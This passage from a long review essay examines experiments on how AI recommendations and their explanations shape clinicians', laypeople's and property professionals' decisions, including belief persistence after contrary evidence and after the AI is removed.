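| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
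| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument about as often as the short answer (30.4% against 30.6%). If the longer reasoning had helped them spot errors, they should have followed it less often. They went along notably often with a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and because the figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone.

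Part of the step-by-step group's lead came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% for the first item on its lists. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Participants' accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the advice could make the most difference. A separate analysis, which kept every case but adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step format.

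So the trial gives some evidence that detailed reasons improve diagnoses, but little that they help radiologists catch a wrong one. The trial ended before any diagnosis could be tested further, but the list might still be useful if a later test ruled out a radiologist's first diagnosis, because it gives four alternatives, whereas the step-by-step argument names only one.

### Where explanations helped

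Some experiments find that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles with a plain AI and with one that explained its predictions. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared, was 79.9% with the plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), and because the dermatologists had AI support both times, the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. But while 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

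*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Each searched 50 head scans for bleeding under three conditions: alone, with an AI's predictions, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as when clinicians worked alone. At those odds, a clinician who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time.

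However, this figure compares the marked scans with no AI at all, so much of the improvement could have come from the prediction rather than the marks. Clinicians did rate the marked scans as more useful than plain predictions. They were also more confident than when working alone, but that too might be due to the prediction.

The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, which is a reasonable argument for explanations that persuade. But when an AI is right 80% of the time, clinicians have four chances to reject right advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. They could be much better at recognising right advice than wrong advice and still lose more accuracy by rejecting it. For example, in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who read the short answer rejected only about one in ten right diagnoses but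 accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones.

An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often, as the narrative did with laypeople. To show that the explanation improved people's judgement, a study would have to find that they followed correct advice more often without following wrong advice more often.

### Influence without a right answer

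Many medical decisions have no agreed right answer, including how to treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a recommendation from a system called AI Clinician, or that recommendation with a chart of the inputs that mattered most.

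The recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without advice had prescribed for the same patients. With the chart, the shift was 85 ml an hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with or without the chart. The chart seems to have added nothing to the AI's influence, but without a correct dose for comparison, nobody can say whether that influence was good or bad.

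Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or the chart may have been too simple. Some doctors complained that the inputs it listed made no physiological sense. An AI that has found a pattern doctors don't know about will tend to give reasons they find implausible, so accurate explanations could be less persuasive than familiar-sounding ones.

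Sepsis would be a good setting for studying revision, because doctors in intensive care can watch how a patient responds to a dose and then adjust it. Nagendran and colleagues note that their written cases left this out, so each doctor prescribed once and moved on to the next patient.

In this study, how useful the doctors said they found the chart had no relation to how closely they followed the recommendations that came with it, so asking doctors about explanations is no substitute for observing them. The same caution applies to interviews such as those in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026). That study interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, while they used a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk of treatment failing. The tool used LIME to show which facts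 had raised or lowered the estimated risk.

The participants made sense of the predictions through clinical measures they already knew, and said that a patient's social circumstances were central to their own judgement of risk. They also said they would come to trust such a tool only over time. These remarks suggest some of the later facts they might take seriously, such as a patient losing stable housing. The model behind the mock-up uses 12 months of a patient's history to predict the next four, so in real use its estimate could change as new results came in. But the mock-up showed three fixed patients with illustrative risk levels, so the interviews couldn't show whether clinicians would change their plans when the estimate changed.

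### When the AI agrees and when it doesn't

The melanoma data in the first section suggested that physicians seldom change a diagnosis when the AI agrees with it. Explanations might strengthen this pattern if people read them differently depending on whether they agree with the AI. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals to admit or discharge invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19, with recommendations from a tool called CORONET. For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and a severity score. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

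When participants' decisions matched the recommendation, the median time per patient was 48 seconds without explanations and 38 seconds with them. When their decisions went against it, the median was 61 seconds without explanations and 84 seconds with them. Wysocki and colleagues interpret the quicker agreement as a sign of possible confirmation bias, and the slower disagreement as a sign that explanations can make people reflect.

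Both readings are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, with the explained cases last, so participants may have sped up because they had got used to the task. Practice can't account for the slower disagreements, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). Extra seconds don't necessarily mean better thinking, since a participant may have spent them puzzling over the chart. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the recommendation, so those who agreed with it could have reached the same view themselves or been persuaded by the tool.

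CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for two of the ten patients, because it assessed only COVID-19 and both patients had dangerous complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation given without an explanation, and 11 followed the one given with an explanation. The explanation may have helped, or the problem may have been easier to spot in the patient whose recommendation was explained.

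*Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis by Victor Rosenbacke at Lund University, examines agreement and conflict on a larger scale, using 4,905 decisions that dermatologists made alone, with AI advice, and with explained AI advice. (He is not the Rosenbacke who ran the ear-infection experiment.) The dermatologists rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, but often did when the AI disagreed. Disagreement led to large gains if the AI was right and large losses if it was wrong. Even the best quarter of dermatologists couldn't reliably tell when the AI was confirming a wrong diagnosis.

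The thesis's abstract doesn't name the source of these decisions. They may come from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, which also had three phases and compared advice with and without explanations. If so, the thesis is a new analysis of existing results and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Victor Rosenbacke interprets the pattern as showing that agreement with the AI makes dermatologists less likely to revise their diagnoses. But a dermatologist has good reason to feel surer when an AI agrees. Suppose the dermatologist is right 75% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 3 × 4 = 12:1, or about 92%. It is then sensible to keep the diagnosis whenever they agree, even though both are wrong in one case in 13, because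 nothing distinguishes that case from the others.

An explanation could help a dermatologist notice that the AI is wrong, for instance if it relies on a finding the dermatologist knows to be mistaken. It could also give the dermatologist more reasons to believe an error they already share with the AI. The thesis's main result is about agreement in general, so it doesn't show which happens more often.

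### From accepting advice to reconsidering it

A first response doesn't show how much evidence would be needed to change it. In the double-counting example, that amount depended on the physician's confidence before the test, so confidence is the most useful measurement in these experiments apart from the decision itself.

In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians' confidence rose significantly with heat maps (by 2.8 points) and narratives (by 3.5 points), but not with the bare prediction. Yet accuracy rose at least as much with the bare prediction. Double counting would produce this extra confidence without extra accuracy, and the extra confidence would make a diagnosis harder to reverse.

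But the narratives also strengthened the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, from 0.08 without the AI to 0.49 with narratives, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A correlation can be high even if everyone is too confident, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. Physicians who feel less sure of the diagnoses they got wrong should be more willing to reopen them. For laypeople, narratives weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong, so those who most needed to reconsider had less warning that they should.

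One part of the study came close to testing whether people revisit decisions. About half the participants judged each image with the AI's help, then reconsidered their answer with the AI's output hidden. Their final accuracy was no different from that of people who had started without it. But they had learned nothing new about the patient before reconsidering, and hiding a recommendation is a much weaker reason to change an answer than a test result that contradicts it.

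Comparing how often people change their minds after accepting a recommendation can also mislead, because an explanation can change who accepts it. Suppose 100 physicians receive a wrong recommendation without an explanation. Eighty accept it, and 20 of those reverse their decision after a contrary test, a revision rate of 25%. Another 100 physicians receive the same recommendation with an explanation, and 90 accept it. Eighty of them are like the first group, and 20 of those 80 reverse their decision. The other ten had doubts from the start and accepted only because of the explanation, and eight of them reverse theirs. The revision rate is now 28 out of 90, or 31%.

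The explanation only persuaded some doubters who then returned to their original view, but their reversals make it look as if the explanation made people more willing to change their minds. At the end, 62 physicians given the explanation still hold the wrong diagnosis, compared with 60 in the group without it. A study of later revision should therefore count everyone who received the recommendation, including those who rejected it at first.

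All of these studies used written cases, stored images or a mock-up, so they don't show how physicians use explanations while treating patients. Hospital records from a working tool could show this if they included the first decision, whether the physician saw an explanation, and any later change. But physicians probably look at explanations more often in difficult cases, which they would also be more likely to revisit without an explanation. To separate the effect of explanations from the effect of difficulty, a hospital would have to randomly choose which patients' cases include explanations.

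## What do people do when later results contradict the AI?

Unlike those written cases, experiments can show people the outcome of each decision. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did this with physicians. An AI classified patients by how well a drug was likely to work for them, in effect recommending treatment for some and not others. The patients' recoveries then contradicted the AI's classifications. The AI gave no explanation, so the experiments show whether physicians keep believing its classifications after contrary results, but not whether a justification would make them believe for longer.

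### Sixty patients with false labels

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug that was still in development. The physicians saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

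The labels were false. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

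| | Exp. 1, "high" | Exp. 1, "low" | Exp. 2, "high" | Exp. 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and after 60 patients they still thought the drug worked better for the "high" group. In Experiment 1, they also rated the reliability of the AI's classification from 1 to 5. The average was 3.65, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who gave the AI a low rating had followed its labels about as much as the others. They gave this rating at the end, so they could have stopped trusting the AI after making most of their decisions.

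Physicians gave the drugs very similar effectiveness ratings in the two experiments (69.5 and 67.6), even though one drug worked and the other didn't. Some physicians may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments. If so, they may have overrated the useless drug partly because of how they read the question. But this can't explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for "low" patients, who also recovered 70% of the time when treated. That gap is therefore the best evidence that physicians still believed the label.

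It is also better evidence than the treatment rates, which are averages over all 60 patients, including the first few, when nobody had reason to doubt the AI.

### How following a label hides its error

By treating "high" patients more often, physicians also changed the results they saw. In Experiment 1, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 "high" patients and 14 "low" ones would recover. A physician who looked only at how often each type of patient recovered would think the AI was right, even though the "low" patients did worse only because fewer of them got the drug.

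In Experiment 2, about 21 patients recovered in each group, so overall recoveries did not support the label. But the average physician would have seen about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, and only about eight "low" patients. Anyone who remembered mainly these successes would recall twice as many in the "high" group. Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see that the drug was useless, and the average physician had left only six or seven "high" patients untreated.

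*Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, a 2015 experiment with a very similar task, describes this mechanism. What people hear about a medicine affects how they use it, which in turn affects what they learn about it.

Still, the average physician had enough evidence to doubt the label. Suppose that, if the AI were right, only 40% of treated "low" patients would recover, instead of 70%. (The 40% is invented, because the label didn't specify a figure.) Each recovery is then 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the label is false, and each failure is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times as likely. The average physician in Experiment 1 treated about 17 "low" patients, of whom about 12 would recover and five would not:

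1.75¹² × 0.5⁵ ≈ 26

This evidence is 26 times as likely if the label is false as if it is true. If a physician treated only seven "low" patients and saw five recover, that evidence would be only about four times as likely if the label is false. So by following the AI's advice more closely, physicians made it look right and collected less evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "low" patients rated the drug higher for that group (the correlations were 0.40 and 0.57). We would expect this if holding back treatment distorted their ratings. But physicians who came to believe the drug worked for "low" patients would also have given it to more of them, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design which caused which.

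### Labels that survive balanced evidence

Skewed evidence is only part of the explanation. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) had already given the task to laypeople, without attributing the classification to an AI or giving reasons for it. The drug worked in the first experiment, with 99 internet users, and had no effect in the second, with 170 psychology students. Some participants had a large budget for the drug and others a tight one, but both budgets were enough to treat everybody.

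Internet users with a tight budget gave the drug to fewer "barely sensitive" than "highly sensitive" patients, and then rated it as less effective for the "barely sensitive" ones. Those with a large budget treated both types at similar rates, so they saw fairly balanced evidence. They still rated the drug as more effective for "highly sensitive" patients, although Vinas and colleagues had expected equal ratings. (The difference in treatment rates was not significant, with p = 0.155, but the rates may still have differed.) In the second experiment, even students with a large budget gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive".

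The physicians don't seem to have done better than these laypeople. If anything, they followed the labels more closely in Experiment 1 than the internet users with a large budget did. The physicians may have trusted the AI or been more cautious with an unproven drug. Those users' large budget also gave them a reason to treat everyone.

Physicians could reasonably treat by the AI's label at first. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have strong grounds not to. The participants also had no prior knowledge of the disease, which was invented, and many probably assumed that somebody had already tested the AI. The final ratings are harder to defend. In the calculation above, a physician would have had to start with odds of more than 26 to 1 in favour of the label to still believe it after 12 of 17 treated patients recovered.

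However, each patient in the task was new, so the results could change what a physician did next but gave no opportunity to revisit an earlier decision. An oncologist who has already started a treatment has a choice to defend, which could make the label's influence stronger than it was here.

### How fast people learn from an AI's mistakes

These results may occur because people learn slowly, even from clear feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment on how fast people learn, in which 240 American adults used a simulated AI that gave no explanations. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer next to the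 AI's and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. The replies indicate how many earlier answers a participant's starting belief is worth. For instance, someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth nine earlier answers, should lower it by 70/10 = 7 points after one wrong answer, to 63%. On average, participants moved only 52% as far as the rule required, which would leave this person at about 66%.

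Some of the slowness may come from how it was measured. People give rough answers to hypothetical questions, and random errors in those answers would make their later updates look too small by comparison.

People also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at travel planning. If a hospital tool reads X-rays well, people might therefore give it undeserved trust when it starts recommending doses.

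But slow learning alone probably wouldn't explain the physicians' ratings. If they had given the evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the factor of 26, the result would have been about five, which still counts against the label. The kind of feedback seems more important. In the three-task experiment, participants saw in every round whether the AI was right. The physicians saw only whether each patient had recovered, and a "low" patient who recovers doesn't contradict a label that only means recovery is less likely. They had to compare groups of patients to discover the error. Feedback in real hospitals is usually more like what the physicians saw, since one patient's recovery rarely settles whether the original recommendation was right.

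### When contradiction moves people too far

People don't always underreact to contradiction. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and estimated again. The AI's recommendation was the new evidence, and it sometimes contradicted the participant's first estimate. It came without an explanation, and no further evidence followed.

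Under Bayes' rule, a recommendation should move people most when they are unsure. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and recommends "Under 21". Someone who initially put the chance of "21 or over" at 50% should drop 30 points, to 20%, while someone who began at 95% should drop only about 12 points, to 83%. Participants instead moved further when the AI contradicted a nearly certain estimate than when they had been undecided. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts this pattern.

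The AI's agreement had surprisingly little effect. Once participants put the probability above about 62%, an "Over 21" recommendation no longer raised it on average. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule would raise 62% to 87%. Agreement from an unexplained AI may therefore not make people much surer of themselves, which is mildly reassuring about false confirmation. But the pattern was less consistent among individuals, and fewer than half the participants met the researchers' test for having such a cut-off.

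Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules fit the average estimates better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under one of them, weighted inertial updating, people move part of the way towards the nearest belief consistent with the recommendation. Someone at 20% who sees "More likely Over 21" moves some of the way towards 50%, while someone at 70% doesn't move, because their belief already fits. A person following this rule doesn't weigh how strong the evidence is. The same broad patterns appeared whether or not the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was.

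If physicians responded to a contrary test result this way, a justification that had made them almost certain of a diagnosis would do less to keep them from revising it than the double-counting account suggests. However, guessing ages from photographs has low stakes. Participants also hadn't acted on their first estimate or had to justify it to anyone, and the research on escalation of commitment suggests that both could matter.

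### What an explanation adds

None of the experiments described so far varied whether people saw the AI's reasons. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, varied this, but its participants received no contrary evidence after the AI's advice. This draft working paper studied 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and divided the points again. Students earned more money for putting points on the correct diagnosis.

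The experiment randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without explanations. An explanation might be that the AI recommended a diagnosis because the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference in points |
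|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Explanations helped by about three points overall because the AI was usually right. However, the paper's abstract is inconsistent with this figure. It gives the differences as +4.3 and −4.6, which would imply an overall gain of only about two points.

Explanations made the most difference when the student and the AI disagreed. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis and then received correct advice gave the right diagnosis in the end 88.4% of the time with an explanation, compared with 74.6% without one. Students who started with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice still gave the right one in the end 21.3% of the time with an explanation, compared with 35.7% without one. When both the student and the AI were right initially, the explanation made almost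 no difference.

Explanations generally made students change their answers more, especially when the AI was wrong. Students also became more confident in both cases, meaning they concentrated their points on fewer diagnoses.

Khanna and colleagues assigned explanations at random, so the experiment gives good evidence that explanations caused these differences. The reason is less certain. The researchers argue that explanations make advice more persuasive regardless of its quality. But an explanation that pointed out the white blood cell count may also have reminded a student of a relevant fact. Persuasion and useful information would both raise accuracy when the AI is right, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

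The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the abstract's further claim that the problem is worst among uncertain people. The gain from right advice with an explanation and the loss from wrong advice with one add up to 8.8 points for the least confident quarter of cases, the smallest total of the four quarters.

### How much harder would a wrong diagnosis be to reverse?

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be for Bayes' rule to justify each student's change of mind. Its true accuracy was about 73%. When the AI was wrong, students without explanations responded as if it were 76% accurate, and those with explanations as if it were 79% accurate. When it was right, the figures were 84% and 88%. By this measure, students gave the advice too much weight even without explanations, and slightly more with them. But Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal, Moehring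 and colleagues that found radiologists gave AI advice too little weight.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how explanations might affect a later decision. Suppose a student thinks a diagnosis is 40% likely (odds of 2:3), and the AI wrongly recommends it. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, its true accuracy would justify raising those odds to about 7:1. A student who treats the AI as 76% accurate would end up at about 8:1, and one who treats it as 79% accurate at about 10:1. To change the first student's mind, a contrary test result would have to be more than about eight times as likely under the other diagnoses. For the second student, it would have to be more than about ten times as likely.

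This is the double counting described earlier, but smaller, because the explanation of wrong advice has a factor of about 1.2 rather than the invented factor of three. The estimate uses averages, and some students may have changed their minds far more. It also assumes that students would respond normally to the test, which the experiment didn't examine. Khanna and colleagues write in their introduction that explanations make wrong recommendations harder to override, but their evidence covers only the first response.

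The format of the advice may matter too. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. When wrong advice came as probabilities, students implicitly treated the AI as 72% accurate without an explanation and 80% accurate with one. When it came as a single diagnosis, the figure was about 80% with or without an explanation. Probabilities convey some doubt about the advice, and adding an explanation might remove that benefit. But the comparison rests on relatively few cases, and the paper reports its statistical strength inconsistently.

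### Explaining only when the AI is confident

If explanations do harm when the AI is wrong, a tool could show them only when the AI is confident. Khanna and colleagues say that selective rules like this would bring 25–40% more benefit than explaining every recommendation. They simulated this using their results, and no student used such a tool. In their table, always explaining raises accuracy by 3.2 points, and explaining only when the AI is confident raises it by 3.8, which is about 19% more. The larger gains come from explaining only to less skilled doctors (4.0 points) and explaining only when the AI is right (4.4 points), but the latter would require knowing the answer in advance.

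Even the 19% is doubtful. The simulated tool is confident in 45% of cases and right in 91% of those. It would therefore explain right advice in about 41% of all cases and wrong advice in about 4%. For the policy of always explaining, the simulation assumes that an explanation adds 6.0 points when the AI is right and subtracts 4.4 when it is wrong. With the same effects, the selective rule would give:

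0.41 × 6.0 − 0.04 × 4.4 ≈ 2.3 points

That is less than the 3.2 points from explaining everything, because the rule withholds many helpful explanations. To reach 3.8, explanations of correct advice would have to add almost ten points in the confident cases, where many students might already be close to the correct answer. At the assumed effects, showing an explanation helps on average whenever the AI is more than about 42% likely to be right, so waiting for 85% confidence would be far too strict.

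This calculation includes only the diagnosis that students gave immediately after reading the advice. If an explanation also makes people slower to abandon a wrong diagnosis when test results arrive, the harm is more than 4.4 points and explanations should appear less often. None of these experiments combines a recommendation, a randomised explanation and later results that contradict the recommendation, so we can't estimate the extra harm from them.

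To test the effect of explanations, half of the physicians in the task used by Vinas and colleagues could receive a reason for each patient's label, while the recoveries stayed the same. If people keep believing reasons after the evidence for them is discredited, as they did in the firefighter experiments, physicians who read the reasons should end with a larger gap between their ratings for "high" and "low" patients than those who don't. If physicians can check the reasons against the recoveries, the gap might instead be smaller.

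## Does an AI's reasoning keep shaping decisions after the tool is gone?

A doctor or loan officer may have to weigh a new fact weeks after reading an AI's reasons. Those reasons can still affect the decision if they changed what the person believes, such as which facts are important. Several experiments have tested this by taking the AI away and observing people's decisions. Participants in all of them saw some of an AI's recommendations, and many in the three main experiments also saw explanations. None of those three experiments later gave people evidence that a recommendation was wrong.

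### Before, during and after

In a before-during-after design, people decide alone, then with the AI, then alone again. Comparing the first stage with the last shows whether anything has changed, but practice or tiredness could also have caused the change. Researchers therefore randomly choose which participants see explanations and which see only the AI's predictions, then compare the two groups:

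lasting effect of explanations = (after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, with predictions only)

For example, in the investment game described below, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 56.5% among people who had seen explanations and rose from 60.3% to 62.7% among people who had seen only predictions. The lasting effect of the explanations was therefore −4.2 − 2.4 = −6.6 percentage points. This calculation assumes that practice and tiredness affected both groups equally, which random assignment makes plausible.

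### Learning from an AI's reasons

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 607 laypeople to play an investment game that resembles lending. For each borrower, participants could keep 10 units of money or invest them. Invested money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. The borrowers came from an earlier study and had already decided whether to repay. Participants saw ten facts about each one, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower was.

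Participants first decided alone whether to invest in each of ten borrowers. They then did the same for 20 new borrowers, this time seeing an AI's prediction of whether each would repay, which served as a recommendation to invest or not. About half of them also saw a LIME chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the borrower. Finally, they decided again about the original ten borrowers, in a different order and without the AI. Nobody told them that these were the same borrowers, and the AI had never made a recommendation about them.

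After the AI was removed, people who had seen only its predictions went back to roughly their original way of judging borrowers, but those who had seen explanations did not. The explanations were charts that presented competitiveness as a strong sign that a borrower wouldn't repay, and patience as a strong sign that they would. While the charts were visible, they raised the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%. Afterward, the increases were still 149% and 59%.

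The charts also showed that agreeableness, which participants had relied on most, had almost no effect on the AI's predictions. Participants gave it 45% less weight while they could see this, then returned to their original view once the AI was gone. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, because participants kept only the lessons that fit their existing beliefs. But the charts also had long bars for competitiveness and patience and short ones for agreeableness, so people may just find it easier to remember that something matters than that it doesn't.

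### Did the explanations teach people something false?

The explanations made people's decisions worse, both while they were visible and afterwards. In the last stage, people who had seen explanations invested with 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 54.7% for people who had seen only predictions. The two groups invested with other borrowers about equally often. Avoiding the most competitive borrowers was a mistake, because 77.4% of them repaid, close to the 79.8% of other borrowers who did.

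These repayment rates mean that somebody who invested with every borrower would have been right nearly 80% of the time, while the AI was right about 69% of the time. Almost anything that made participants more cautious would therefore have lowered their accuracy. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz explain in the online appendix, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, that the game used 50 borrowers, while the AI had learned from 1,054 other people. Competitiveness may have predicted repayment in that larger group, in which case participants learned a real pattern that didn't help with these 50. The experiment is better evidence that people kept using the AI's reasons than that doing so usually harms their decisions.

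### Experts and apartment prices

Bauer and colleagues tested for confirmation bias more directly with 153 German property professionals, who averaged 13.8 years in the industry. The professionals priced apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed in only three ways: the city, whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. They used sliders to show how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price per square metre. They then priced eight other apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values, and afterwards completed the slider task again.

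Professionals with no help and those with only predictions changed their beliefs about each feature by an average of about €166 and €165. Those who saw SHAP values changed theirs by €299. To see whether they had moved towards the AI's reasoning, Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a mixture:

later belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

This resembles the weight of advice, except that people adopted a reason instead of a final answer. Seeing explanations raised the weight people gave the explanation by about 25 percentage points and lowered the weight they gave their earlier belief by about the same amount.

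The test for confirmation bias compared explanations that agreed with the professional about whether a feature raised or lowered the price (confirming) with those that didn't (conflicting). Confirming explanations had a weight of 0.47 and conflicting ones 0.30. Among beliefs that professionals had been confident about, the weights were 0.45 and 0.15, respectively.

Suppose two confident professionals see an explanation in which a high share of Green voters adds €650 to the price. One already thought it raised the price, and the other thought it lowered the price. The explanation contributes about €290 to the first person's later belief (0.45 × 650) and about €98 to the second person's (0.15 × 650).

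Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give the explanation the same weight in both cases, but this holds only if the person already knows how reliable the AI is. A professional who has watched balconies raise prices for years could reasonably conclude that an AI that deducts money for a balcony is faulty. That conclusion would produce the same pattern, and the professionals had no results they could use to judge the AI's reliability.

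The role of confidence is also less certain than the two weights suggest. The extra weight on confirming explanations was 0.30 for beliefs held with high confidence and 0.11 for beliefs held with low confidence, and the lower figure wasn't statistically significant. But based on the standard errors, the gap between the two is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

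It is also unclear how people absorb more from explanations that agree with them if they hardly read those explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two studies in which participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. Perhaps people can take in three SHAP values at a glance, but not a longer explanation.

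### The wrong city

Finally, each property professional priced one apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. They did this without help from the AI, which had no data from Chemnitz. The table shows their average estimates in euros per square metre.

| Shown earlier | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,752 | 5,231 | +479 |
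| Predictions only | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | 3,140 | 6,092 | +2,952 |

The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown a difference of about €1,265 between districts with many and few Green voters. The professionals who saw those values applied a difference more than twice as large in a cheaper city where the pattern might not hold. Most of the effect came from those whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most.

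However, only 59 professionals saw SHAP values, and each priced a single Chemnitz apartment, so each average in the bottom row probably comes from around 20 people. The result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The three groups' estimates were about equally far from the real prices, so the explanations changed the professionals' errors but didn't clearly make them less accurate.

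This kind of spillover could affect how people revisit decisions, because they have to judge how much a new fact matters. If an AI's reasons have taught a loan officer that late payments matter more than income, the officer might not see an applicant's later pay rise as a good enough reason to reopen a refusal, even if the officer no longer uses the AI.

### No results between the stages

Participants in both experiments received no feedback between stages. Bauer and colleagues left it out because it would have made the effects of explanations harder to isolate, and because people in real jobs often wait a long time for results. So participants in the investment game didn't learn that competitive borrowers were repaying, and those pricing apartments didn't see the real prices. We therefore don't know how much contrary evidence it would take to undo what participants had learned from the explanations.

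Unlike people in the belief perseverance experiments, these participants had no reason to drop what they had learned. Feedback on only the investments they made might not have corrected them, because they would have collected less of the relevant evidence, like the physicians who treated fewer "low" patients. Bauer and colleagues suggest that explanations which support people's existing beliefs might even make them more forgiving when they see the AI fail, but didn't test this.

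### Right answers with wrong reasons

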